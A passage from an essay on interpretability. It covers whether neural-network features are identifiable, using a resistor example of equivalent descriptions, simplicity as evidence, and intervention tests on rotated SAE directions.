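Joshi, Mueller and colleagues defend a fourth view, that features are identifiable only relative to stated assumptions and the experiments available. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, we can't tell which of them a direction represents until we find or create cases where only one changes.

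On this view, researchers should say what they are trying to measure, which interventions they allow, and which answers they can't tell apart. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on how the features will be used. For example, a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear remixing of the features. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge may require individual features.

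*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses a similar idea as a formula. A researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(the network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from μ. After these choices, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network, not a matter of taste. If several tie, the method should report them all. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that answer everything perfectly, and permitting more kinds of explanation can never shrink it.

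A researcher could abuse this freedom by permitting only one candidate and then claiming that the data identify it. The paper's safeguard is to report such restrictions as assumptions. Researchers don't always word their claims so carefully. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

The magnetised iron filing was already different before anyone brought a magnet, so whether a feature exists is a separate question from whether evidence can identify it. The fourth view leaves open whether the feature exists, and a realist can accept everything it says about evidence.

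### One circuit, several correct descriptions

Sometimes there is more than one correct list of features. In an example from Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, a current I flows through a resistor with temperature T, resistance R and voltage V. Sensors can measure all four quantities, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α depends on the material. The four quantities therefore have only two degrees of freedom.

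Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45°C, the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives 11 volts. A method that reports only the temperature and current loses no information, because we can calculate the resistance and voltage from them. A method that reports all four is also correct. Resistance and voltage would also be enough, but temperature and resistance would not, because they leave the current unknown.

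By contrast, an explanation in which resistance falls to 90 ohms at 45°C predicts 9 volts instead of 11, which is a real conflict that measuring the voltage can settle.

We can tell the two situations apart by looking for a rule that translates each explanation into the other and preserves every prediction. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave an extreme example in *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975). If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics book, the new book contradicts the old one, but only the names have changed.

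The predictions have to include the effects of interventions. Suppose someone replaces the resistor with one that has a resistance of 220 ohms at the same temperature, and keeps the current at 0.1 amperes. The voltage is now 22 volts, but the old two-item description still predicts 11. Resistance can now vary independently of temperature, so there are three degrees of freedom, and two items no longer give a complete description.

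Two equally good descriptions of the world can be conflicting claims about a network. One network might store the circuit's voltage in its activations, while another stores the current and resistance and multiplies them when needed. The two networks could give the same answers but would respond differently if we changed the activations that supposedly hold the voltage.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite one such conflict, in which two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Saying that explanations serve different purposes wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

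### When is simplicity evidence?

When several explanations fit, researchers often choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity as a sign of truth, but they note that measures of it can disagree. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the resistor example, the two-item list posits fewer quantities, but including voltage in the list makes a rule about voltage shorter.

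Simplicity is a reason to believe an explanation when the simpler one makes riskier predictions. Suppose we run ten interventions, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 patterns of results. A simple algorithm predicts exactly one pattern. A flexible alternative can fit any pattern and makes them all equally likely. If the predicted pattern appears, it was 1,024 times as probable under the simple algorithm as under the flexible one. If we considered the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that the simple algorithm is correct rises to 99.9%.

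If two explanations give the same probability to every possible result, no experiment can distinguish them. Simplicity isn't evidence for either one. A speed of zero is simpler than 10 kilometres per second, but that doesn't make it more likely that the solar system is at rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so preferring small explanations doesn't single one out. Choosing one is then only a convention, like choosing a canonical representative.

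Background knowledge can make the choice more than a convention. If we knew that training usually produces sparse mechanisms, we would have a reason to expect the sparser of two equally good explanations to be true. But we would need evidence that training does this, and the sparser explanation can still be wrong in particular cases. In feature absorption, for example, the sparser dictionary was not the planted one.

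### What would change each side's mind?

Realists don't yet have a complete list of features for any large model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that even very large dictionaries don't provide a reliable inventory. The realist case would be much stronger if methods with different assumptions kept finding the same units, and if those units predicted the effects of new interventions. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, because methods that share an assumption can all make the same mistake.

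A small example shows how interventions could favour one set of directions. Suppose two SAEs find the same plane, but one describes it with the directions z₁ and z₂ and the other with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The rest of the network computes

max(0, z₁ − 1) + max(0, z₂ − 1).

Starting from zero, we move two units along each direction separately and record each output. We then add the two outputs to predict the output of both moves together.

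| Directions | First move alone | Second move alone | Predicted together | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 1.83 |

Simple addition works for the original directions, but describing the network in the rotated ones requires a more complicated rule. If addition kept predicting new combinations correctly, that would be a good reason to think that later layers treat z₁ and z₂ as separate units. It would also count against the view that only the shared plane is real. But if the network computed z₁ + z₂, addition would work for both pairs, and this test would give no reason to prefer either.

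Realism would look less plausible if methods reached near-perfect reconstruction but still disagreed, and no intervention favoured one answer over another. That result would fit the invariance view, provided the methods agreed on something substantial, such as a subspace. If the structure they shared kept shrinking as researchers added methods, little would count as real on that view.

Pragmatists should change their minds if identifiable features turn out to be more dependable. To test this, researchers could choose one group of steering vectors only for their success on current tasks, and a second group that also passes identifiability tests. If the second group failed less often on new kinds of prompts, identifying the right features would be useful even to people who don't care whether those features are real. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list the link between identifiability and reliable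 control as an open question.

The assumption-relative view would matter less in practice if researchers could replace sparsity with a quite different assumption and still recover the same features. But if each assumption produced a different set of features, and all the sets predicted the effects of interventions equally well, researchers would have no basis for calling any one set the true features.
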